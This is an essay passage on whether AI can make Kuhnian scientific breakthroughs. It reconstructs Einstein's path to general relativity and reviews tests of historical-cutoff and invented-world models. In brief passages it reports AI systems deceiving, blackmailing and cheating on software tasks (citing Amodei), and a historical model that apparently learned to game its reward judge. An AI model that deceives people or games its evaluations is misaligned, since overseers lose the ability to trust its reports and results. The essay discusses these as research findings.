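Japanese researchers described CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and said they didn't know what they were for. In 2005, once databases held enough viral DNA for comparison, three groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. Experiments on yoghurt-making bacteria confirmed this in 2007. Two biologists pointed out in 2008 that a way to destroy chosen DNA sequences could be useful, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to direct the cutting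 enzyme to a chosen target. Scientists therefore repurposed the system about five years after they understood it. Much of the earlier delay came from missing data, one of Amodei's own limiting factors, so the case is weaker evidence than he thought that biology was held back by a lack of intelligence.

CRISPR gene editing wasn't revolutionary in Kuhn's sense either. Biologists already wanted to edit genes and had tools that cut DNA at chosen places, although these took much more work to design. CRISPR made editing cheaper and easier but didn't change the accepted account of genes and inheritance. The discovery that bacteria can acquire immunity and pass it on to their descendants comes closer to being revolutionary. It changed what microbiologists thought bacteria could do, and several journals rejected the paper by Francisco Mojica, one of the people who proposed it. Even so, CRISPR gene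 editing changed the work of far more laboratories than the discovery of this immunity did.

### Why Kuhn would not have hired the B student

Wolf says that science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed". Kuhn argued against a similar view in *The Essential Tension*, a lecture he gave in 1959 at a conference on how to identify creative scientists. Other people there prized divergent thinking. Kuhn replied that scientists also need to think within a tradition, and that their education trains them to do so through textbooks and standard exercises. The tension in his title is between loyalty to a tradition and willingness to break with it, and he thought a good scientist needs both.

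Thorough training also helps scientists notice anomalies, as Kuhn argued in *Structure* too, because only people who know a theory well can tell its important failures from their own mistakes. In Kuhn's description, the successful innovator enjoys playing intricate games by established rules and, by doing so, discovers new rules and new pieces. This directly answers Wolf's remark about Go, because on this view people usually invent a new game by playing the old one well. Kuhn limited the argument to basic science and allowed that inventors might need a different education, so Edison, another of Wolf's examples, does not count against it.

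Einstein's assumption that the speed of light is constant fits Kuhn's account well. It defied common sense, as Wolf says, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which physicists already accepted, contained a single fixed speed for light. Einstein took that more seriously than most of his colleagues did.

Wolf's claim that top marks are not enough holds up, and his own career illustrates it fairly well. There is little evidence for his stronger suggestion, that being good at school partly caused his trouble. But this doesn't mean that a machine with top marks is halfway to a scientific revolution. The scientists Kuhn described found anomalies because they spent years making measurements whose results they expected from a theory. A language model that only reads will mostly find anomalies that somebody has already thought worth writing down.

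### What "compliant" can mean

Wolf's term "yes-men" covers habits that have different causes. The most familiar is agreeing with users. People who rate a model's answers tend to reward flattery, so the model learns to flatter. Developers can train against this, but doing so would do little for revolutionary science, because a model could disagree with its users and still only repeat what textbooks say.

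Deferring to the literature matters more. Copernicus hesitated for years to publish because he feared ridicule, so a person can be timid in front of colleagues and still reject their central assumption. The evidence that AI defers to the literature is mixed. Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several AI agents propose and criticise hypotheses. Jedlička reports that the chemist Derek Lowe found that a leukaemia treatment target it had presented as new was already in the literature. AlphaGo is evidence against deference, as is any case in which a proof checker judges the result, because a valid proof doesn't need anyone's approval.

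Never starting an inquiry is a separate failing. Jedlička calls AI assistants "fundamentally reactive" because they wait for a researcher's request. This is partly a product design choice, and engineers can write a program that keeps prompting a model to find its own projects. Whether those projects are any good is a harder question.

Wolf's word "obedient" also fits the systems less well than it seems to. Amodei lists flattery among the behaviours that developers have seen, but he also lists deception, blackmail and cheating on software tasks, and he takes this as evidence that AI systems are hard to control. A model that cheats on a test is disobedient, but that is not the same as questioning the foundations of physics.

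### What could prove Wolf wrong

Wolf wants tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints and ask non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. He suggests choosing a recent discovery that the model was not trained on and checking whether the model starts to ask the right questions. He admits this is difficult, because most models are trained on nearly everything.

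Rewarding a model for challenging accepted knowledge can also encourage many false objections. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 textbook claims are wrong, and a model objects to 9 of those 10 but also to 5 per cent of the correct ones. It will raise about 509 objections, of which 9 are right. A researcher who followed them all up would waste more than 98 per cent of the effort, so a useful test has to penalise bad objections as well as reward good ones. Testing a model on a known discovery makes marking easier, but it gives no credit for an equally good question that scientists happened not to ask.

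Wolf had already said he was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. This would not change his mind, because he did not think it would count as a paradigm shift. Much of what followed was this kind of result. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The result is extraordinary, but it solved a problem that Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859.

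Other parts of the essay now look wrong. Wolf wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. By August 2026, Jedlička judged that results in mathematics and science had refuted the strongest claims that AI only recombines what it has read. He also found no AI discovery that had changed a paradigm, and noted that the greatest successes had mostly solved specific problems within established frameworks. The proofs of that autumn came after he wrote, but they solved problems of that same kind.

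The clearest counterexample to Wolf would be a new area of research that a model proposed without prompting and that specialists then took up. Wolf says much the same about mathematics, giving the example of linking unrelated fields to open a new one. Recognising such a case could take a long time. McClintock waited more than thirty years for her Nobel Prize, so anyone who insists on that sort of recognition cannot be refuted soon. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) adds that experts may not agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Wolf also limited his prediction to current trends, so if developers find a way to reward models for questioning what they know and a revolution follows, he can say he recommended this.

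Neither man has changed his view much. According to Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* (2025), Wolf still thought in October 2025 that current models were unlikely to produce major breakthroughs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei still expected his country of geniuses within a few years. The view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was closer to Amodei's. He wrote in June 2025 that the following year would probably bring systems that could reach novel insights.

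Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between theirs. Like Wolf, he has said that inventing a game as good as Go would be a better sign of creativity than a brilliant move, but he treats what current models lack as a research problem. Jedlička cites him in January 2026 on the need for models that keep learning after release and have better long-term memory. Hassabis has also proposed testing whether a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which is close to the test Wolf sketched.

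## How Einstein reached general relativity, and whether a language model could

General relativity, the theory in Hassabis's proposed test, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Albert Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915, and historians have reconstructed much of his route from his notebooks, papers and letters. He chose a problem, invented concepts, rejected assumptions and did many calculations, some of them wrong. These steps may not be equally hard for a machine.

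### A review article and a tiny discrepancy

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein to review special relativity for his journal. In this theory, which Einstein had published two years earlier, lengths and times depend on the observer's motion, so observers can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same moment. For the review, he had to check the rest of physics against it. The historian John Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that electrodynamics needed no change and mechanics needed some, but gravity was harder to reconcile with the theory. In Newton's theory the Sun's pull reaches the Earth instantly, which makes sense only if everyone agrees on what is happening "now" in both places.

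The obvious fix was to have gravity travel at the speed of light, so that the Earth would respond to a movement of the Sun about eight minutes later. There were many ways to do this, and Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski, two of the leading mathematicians of the day, saw no great difficulty. Einstein noticed that in the revised theories a body moving sideways would fall slightly more slowly than one dropped straight down. Other physicists knew this and dismissed the effect as too small to matter, but it bothered Einstein because it meant that Galileo's rule that all bodies fall alike was not exactly true. So Einstein began by choosing a problem, and like Pavlov he chose one that his colleagues had noticed and dismissed.

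He then had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person in free fall feels no weight. In Newton's physics, this is true because inertial mass, which measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, happens to always equal gravitational mass, which measures how strongly it responds to gravity. Einstein decided that this could not be a coincidence. He imagined a physicist who wakes up in a closed box, far from any star, while something pulls the box along with constant acceleration. Whatever the physicist lets go of drops to the floor, and everything drops at the same rate. Einstein asserted that there was a real gravitational field in the box. This is his principle of equivalence. He had invented a concept, because "gravitational field" now covered the effects of acceleration, and he had rejected the assumption that accelerating through empty space and standing still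 in gravity are physically different.

### How far light falls in a cabin

The principle applies to everything in the box, including light. Suppose a cabin 3 metres wide accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of free fall on Earth, and a flash of light sets off horizontally from one wall. The time it takes to cross is

t = 3 m ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s) = 10⁻⁸ s.

During the crossing, the cabin's acceleration carries the floor towards the light by

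d = ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ m.

To the physicist inside, the light has fallen by that distance. If the principle is right, light must fall the same distance in a cabin standing on the ground. That distance is less than a third of the width of a proton, so no instrument of the time could have detected the effect.

Much of Einstein's work in the next few years was calculating what else followed from the principle of equivalence. He found that clocks run slower deeper in a gravitational field, and that sunlight should therefore be redder than light from the same elements on Earth, by about two parts in a million. He also predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend, but the principle gave only about half the bending that the finished theory predicts. The other half comes from the curvature of space, which he had not yet thought of.

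### Curved geometry and the wrong equations

In the summer of 1912 Einstein turned to the mathematics of curvature, with help from Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate. On a flat sheet, Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between two nearby points. On a curved surface the rule for distance varies from place to place, and a set of numbers called the metric specifies it. Einstein used the metric of space and time to represent gravity, so that a falling body follows the straightest path available. He had rejected the assumption that space and time are flat, and he had a new concept of gravity, but Bernhard Riemann and others had already developed the mathematics in the nineteenth century for its own sake.

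Einstein and Grossmann still needed field equations, which specify how matter and energy determine the curvature. Finding them was mostly calculation, and it went wrong. According to *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011), they came "within a hair's breadth" of the final theory late in 1912 but missed it. They dropped one promising candidate because they thought it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and steady, but their assumption about steady fields was wrong.

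Einstein also wrote down, and abandoned, the equations he would publish three years later in the first of his November 1915 papers. Janssen and Renn (2015) explain why in *Arch and scaffold*. The equations hold in many coordinate systems, which are ways of labelling points in space and time. To compare the equations with Newton's law, a physicist today picks a convenient system for that problem only. Einstein made the choice a permanent part of the theory, which removed terms from the equations. The shortened equations did not let him treat the outward force on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity, which he wanted to do.

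In June 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which Einstein had worked out partly by analogy with electromagnetism. The equations were wrong, and he defended them for over two years. Norton points out that they even contradicted the principle of equivalence. His *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* argues that a second requirement, the conservation of energy and momentum, had more influence on this stage of the work.

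In September 1915 Einstein found that the 1913 equations failed for rotation too, and in October he found a mistake in his argument that no other equations were possible. He then sent the Prussian Academy four papers on four consecutive Thursdays in November, hurrying because the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. In the first, he returned to the equations he had abandoned. The third explained the old discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, a drift of 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations.

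Even this last stage involved more than calculating. Einstein wrote to a colleague that the key had been to redefine the gravitational field, and he called his old definition "a fateful prejudice". He later claimed that a purely mathematical principle had led him to the equations. Janssen and Renn consider this highly misleading and think that physical arguments brought him back to the equations, although they admit that the evidence does not settle whether the physical or the mathematical arguments came first.

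### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used this history to argue that current large language models (LLMs) could not have invented general relativity. The paper borrows a classification of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Induction infers a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact.

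Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no prediction error for a trained system to reduce. Experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass were equal to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit. It was about a tenth of an arcsecond per revolution, or one part in 12 million of a full circle, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan.

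Deduction would not have been enough either. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory and even find the mistake about steady fields. But deduction starts from those assumptions, so it cannot supply them. That leaves abduction. Zahavy holds that Einstein managed it by simulating physical experience, such as the feeling of falling, and that a language model has only words about falling. He concludes that such models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. He proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable and observing the result.

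### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The claim about induction has experimental support. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. The model was small by current standards, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It predicted orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit), even in solar systems it had not seen.

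The researchers then trained the network further to output the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-finding program, a distant descendant of BACON, to turn its answers into a law. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program instead found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time, so the program did not cause the failure.

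Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so their network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, which kept small errors from building up. Given a hundred past positions, their transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the last two positions, which are enough to work out a planet's velocity, its internal numbers encoded Newton's force almost exactly (an R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the longer history).

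The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so a developer who selected for accuracy would have kept the Keplerian network and discarded the Newtonian one. This supports Zahavy's view that learning to predict does not by itself produce a theory. But the result also counts against a structural barrier, because a simple restriction was enough to change what the same kind of network learned. Liu and colleagues already knew the answer when they chose the restriction, and they had to know what force was to look for it inside the network. These networks were also trained only on positions, whereas a language model is trained on physicists' arguments about what would count as an explanation.

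### From "no signal" to "no mechanism"

Einstein had no more data than a machine would have had, so the missing error signal doesn't distinguish him from one. It does mean that he didn't reach general relativity by fitting a formula to observations. To show that language models could only reach it that way, Zahavy needs evidence of what they can do with physical arguments, and he offers little. He cites Vafa and colleagues and some 2024 work on models' trouble with arithmetic. There was also slightly more error signal than he allows, since Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht in December 1907 that he hoped to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit.

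Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also classes proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's theory as a deductive task. That would cover much of the problem-finding, though perhaps not the most important part. Poincaré and Minkowski knew that Newton's gravity needed changing and were content with an ordinary repair. A program that only detected contradictions might have stopped there too. Einstein went further because he would not accept even a tiny violation of Galileo's rule. He made this judgement about which flaws matter before he thought of the falling person, and it did not require him to imagine a sensation.

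Nobody can deduce the axioms of a new theory from an old theory that contradicts them, but a reasoner can guess an axiom, deduce its consequences and drop it if they fail. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was already well known. Someone could write a rule for treating a known coincidence as a law, much as Aguilar and Aguirre wrote one for Einstein's earlier reasoning about time, but the hard part is choosing the right coincidence.

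After his happiest thought, Einstein still had most of the theory to find. Zahavy lists seven requirements that guided him, one of which extends the principle of relativity to accelerated motion. Norton reports a growing consensus that the finished theory does not do this in any interesting way. Zahavy suggests that a machine could discard faulty requirements by trying different subsets. Seven requirements have only 128 subsets, but the machine would still have to choose between the resulting theories with hardly any data.

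### Whether the jump needs a body

Einstein reported that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. This is evidence about how he worked, but it doesn't rule out reaching the same idea another way. Michael Farmer's *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) defends a narrow exception, in which someone recognises that two separately developed structures are the same. A suitable diagram or notation could reveal this without any physical interaction. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration may be such a case. Farmer proposes a design for a system that would look for such identities, but does not claim that current models have general scientific creativity.

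Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, also reject the need for a body but think models lack something else. They cite a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory, largely by deduction. But physicists developed quantum field theory only after 1915, so Einstein could not have derived the equations that way.

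Their own example is Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the formula E = hν, according to which matter exchanges energy with light of frequency ν only in units of size hν. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Balani and Panda argue that Planck changed the rules because he could not afford to keep them. They propose that a system can invent a new axiom only if the physical cost of its computation, E_cost, rises with its error, ε:

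∂E_cost/∂ε > 0.

A language model does not meet this condition, because a false sentence takes no more energy to produce than a true one. The paper's evidence comes from someone else's experiment. Ahmed Gamal Eldin gave three Llama models tasks ranging from recalling established results to reasoning about unfamiliar situations. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent, but its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, changed by only 0.011 units. So the model's confidence barely changed even when most of its answers were wrong.

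That is a real weakness, but it concerns confidence rather than invention. It is also doubtful that people meet the proposed condition, since Balani and Panda do not show that a physicist's brain uses more energy when a theory is false. An error can raise energy use only after something detects it. A language model that tries again whenever a proof checker rejects its proof already uses more computation when it is wrong. Balani and Panda suggest building a system whose energy use rises with its errors and checking whether its hypotheses improve, but they have not done this.

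Planck is also a weaker example than they suggest. In October 1900 he learned of new infrared measurements that contradicted the formula he had been defending, so he had the kind of error signal that Einstein mostly lacked. He fitted a new formula to the data, then looked for a derivation. Physicists began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" only about a decade later. His case does support the narrower point against Zahavy, because he got to E = hν by counting ways to distribute energy, without imagining any bodily experience.

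### Finding the laws of invented worlds

A more direct test is to ask models for the laws of an imaginary world. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, did this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent per second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

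Each model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to propose rules that explained them, without using banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy". It then had to restate the rules precisely, make predictions about new situations and review its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that received only the model's earlier written answers. Two language models judged the results, and when they disagreed too often, a person settled the disagreements. Each model made five attempts per world, and an attempt passed only if it passed each of the first three stages. In the first two worlds, the set of rules also had to be well organised.

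| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The first row understates what the models did. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made correct predictions in all five attempts, but three of them failed for poor organisation. Without the organisation requirement, 9 of the 15 attempts would have passed. The models had no physical experience of a world where F = mv, so these passes count against the idea that proposing an unfamiliar law requires such experience. The models' results are still some way from Einstein's achievement, because Zhang chose observations that contained the law and asked the models to look for it.

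In Decay World, none of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common error was reverting to ordinary physics and treating energy as the quantity that decayed. If a spring's swing shrinks by 1 per cent per second, a swing of 10 centimetres falls to 3.7 after 100 seconds, whereas if its energy shrinks at that rate, the swing is still about 6 centimetres.

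When models failed to find the rules of Decay World, it was most often because they did not state that a single rate governs all four kinds of change. They could describe the spring, the cup, the top and the orbit separately. Einstein's central step in 1907 was to unify two things in this way, so this failure is more relevant to Zahavy's question than the arithmetic. The models were also poor at spotting their mistakes. Across the three worlds, they reported no earlier error in 67 to 83 per cent of attempts where their rules or predictions were wrong.

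### An empty cell in a table

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, ask what AI has contributed to physics so far. They sort discoveries into three rough categories and give examples by people and by AI, including these:

| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting how proteins fold |
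| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus | ? |

They place general relativity in Category C and find no AI discovery that belongs there. They attribute this to a lack of judgement rather than creativity, since AI systems have made surprising moves in Go and in mathematics. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the scarce skill is judging which questions are worth the effort. Leading physicists do this partly by a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. This explanation fits what Einstein did in 1907 better than Zahavy's does, because Einstein's decision to take the sideways-motion effect seriously was a judgement of this kind.

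Readers can easily infer too much from the empty cell. Einstein took his mathematical framework from Riemann's successors, so a machine could match him without inventing any mathematics. Shalyt and colleagues put the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, in Category B, although they treat finding its successor as a goal for AI. Human physicists have added very little to Category C in recent decades, so a few years without an entry from AI is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

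Shalyt and colleagues raise this last difficulty themselves, suggesting that AI may not have found the next general relativity because no simple, testable theories remain. They think it is too early to conclude this, and propose trying AI where a simple theory certainly exists, either in artificial worlds with hidden laws or by training it only on text from before relativity. If AI succeeded there but still found nothing in real physics, the reason might be that physics has no such theories left to find. Zhang's models did not meet that standard in Decay World, which has one short law. None of the 15 attempts both found the law and applied it correctly.

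## Language models trained only on old texts

The best-known proposal for training AI on text from before relativity comes from Demis Hassabis. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested giving a system only the knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that if this is possible, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. His test needs a historical-cutoff model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date.

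What a success would show depends on the cutoff date. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have Einstein's principle of equivalence in its training text, and this is the idea Zahavy thinks language models can't reach. The model would still have to find the rest of the theory, which took Einstein another four years. That would be remarkable, but it wouldn't refute Zahavy unless the training text stopped before Einstein's 1907 review.

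In May 2026, five researchers published a more detailed protocol called the Einstein Test. It has four steps:

1. A developer submits the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system can learn from this collection and from nothing else.
3. The testing team tells the system which problems scientists of the time had not solved, while trying not to point to clues that look important only in hindsight.
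4. Other experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experimental result that scientists could have obtained at the time, the assistants supply it. If the experiment was not feasible, the system can design another, and the assistants have to get somebody to carry it out.

The test ends when the system reports success or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

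Because the committee picks the breakthrough after the developer has submitted the system, nobody can tune a system specifically to rediscover relativity. The system can also request new data, an option Hassabis doesn't mention in his proposal. The third step is the weak point. For special relativity, the suggested task is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a consequence of the theory, and physicists first measured it in 1938. Nobody before 1905 listed it as an unsolved problem, so the question would give away part of the answer.

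### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar in 2026 with an earlier cutoff. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Hla trained it further on some 2,600 physics works, and then on example answers written by a modern language model. He then used reinforcement learning, with a modern model scoring GPT-1900's explanations of results that contradict nineteenth-century physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, lists the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay as such results.

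In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them leave faster, whereas higher-frequency light does. In 1905 Einstein explained this by treating light as separate packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency. GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*.

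That resembles half of Einstein's idea, but the other half, the link between energy and frequency, explains the effect. The answer may not have been new either. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes had proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. GPT-1900 may simply have applied a phrase from its training data to a different kind of ray.

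Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a falling lift. The model occasionally gave an interesting answer, but 张 reports that it mostly failed, usually imitating the wording of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. Even a good answer would have been weak evidence, because the prompt supplied the scenario that Einstein had to think of himself.

Hla suspects that some of the better answers were plausible parroting and that the model learned to game its judge. His training method makes both likely. A judge that has read modern physics will tend to prefer an answer that mentions packets of energy, even if the reasoning around it is empty, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers more common. A model can therefore drift towards quantum theory without reading anything written after 1900. The version Hla describes peaked at 0.58 on his physics evaluation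 during training, and a later version did better. Either better reasoning or closer imitation of the answers the judge favours would raise the score.

### Talkie and its surprise at later events

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published up to the end of 1930, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Its developers wanted to know how well it anticipates the future, so they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising it found each one:

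surprise = −log₂(p) ÷ n

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of the description, and n is the length in bytes, which for English is roughly the number of characters. Each additional bit means the model assigned the text half the probability. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to a different list of events. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on events after it. For a description of 100 characters, the difference is 47 bits, which means Talkie assigned the later text a probability about a hundred trillion times lower. Some of this difference probably comes from new words, such as "television", rather than from the events themselves.

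Levine and his colleagues also plan to test whether models like Talkie can arrive at inventions and discoveries made after the models' training cutoffs. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process used in photocopiers. So far they have reported a more modest experiment, in which they gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few example Python programs and had them write new ones. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

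This is a small success, but a computer can run the program and check it, so no modern judge has to decide whether the answer sounds right, as one does in the relativity tests. Turing's paper would be a much harder case to score, because its main contribution was a definition of what it means to compute something.

In April 2026 the team was training a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), an October paper presenting a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, surveys similar models and still lists only Talkie-1930 from this team.

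### How later knowledge gets in

If text from after the cutoff leaks into the training data, a model can appear to discover something it was trained on. Levine and his colleagues built a filter to remove such text, but an earlier version of Talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Leaks can come from misdated documents or from old books with modern introductions or footnotes. The team found that modern AI systems also sometimes insert modern facts when they transcribe scanned pages.

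Luo and colleagues measured leakage more directly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text dated from 1700 to 1913. They were stricter than Hla about teaching it to answer questions. Apart from common function words such as "the", each example answer could contain only words from a particular pre-1913 passage. They then asked several models about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model mark the answers. The figures below count an answer as correct if it included an accurate detail that was not in the question.

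| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for about seven of the 1,168 later events (0.6 per cent), or about one under a stricter rule that also required the right year. These low figures partly reflect poor recall. The model gave a correct detail for only 20.3 per cent of the earlier events, although its training text presumably mentions most of them. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3 per cent of the later events are in its training text (0.6 ÷ 20.3). This estimate could be too high, because some of the seven may be lucky guesses, or too low, because the training text probably mentions leaked events less often than earlier ones.

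Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to library catalogues. The catalogue date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so volumes published long after the cutoff can pass a date filter. The journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, and a late volume is probably why an earlier version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Physics journals are also series. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, and in 1920 it published the eclipse measurements that confirmed Einstein's prediction about starlight. One misdated volume like that could spoil a test of whether a model can derive relativity, while barely affecting a score based on general history. The risk also grows with model size, because larger models memorize more of their training text, including any text from after the cutoff date.

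### What a failure by a small model means

Existing historical models are too weak to derive general relativity, so their failures reveal little about what better language models could do. Luo and colleagues tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of the harder questions from school science exams, most with four possible answers. Before Hla's additional physics training, GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent right, no better than guessing. TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent and Talkie 35.6 per cent, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6 per cent.

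The exam's modern English explains part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3 to 36.0 per cent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Qwen3-4B, the modern model, still led by 18 percentage points.

More computing power would help only up to a point, because nobody can produce more text from before 1911. Levine and his colleagues estimate that with a 1930 cutoff they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. The text is also full of scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

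The training data for Talkie and TypewriterLM is also almost entirely in English, but Einstein and Minkowski published in German and Poincaré mostly in French. A test of whether a machine could follow Einstein's route should at least use a model trained on the papers he was answering.

Developers might get round some of these limits with reinforcement learning, which has contributed a lot to the mathematical skill of modern models. They could train a historical model on mathematics known before the cutoff and use a proof checker to score it. Unlike Hla's judge, a proof checker contains nothing about quanta or curved space, so it would not steer the model towards them. This training would make the model better at deriving the consequences of an idea. The test is meant partly to show whether it would also make the model better at choosing ideas.

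### Hiding the answer from a modern model

Another approach is to use a capable modern model and disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues recast landmark discoveries as puzzles without the specialist terms, then ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This avoids the shortage of old text, but it only works if the models don't recognize the discoveries.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model saw pairs of explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the phenomenon. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory. Another was the quasicrystal explanation, in which atoms are ordered in a pattern that never repeats exactly, and Linus Pauling's view that the materials were ordinary crystals grown together. With the real names, the model was right in 87 per cent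 of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary labels, it was right in 48 per cent, about the same as guessing.

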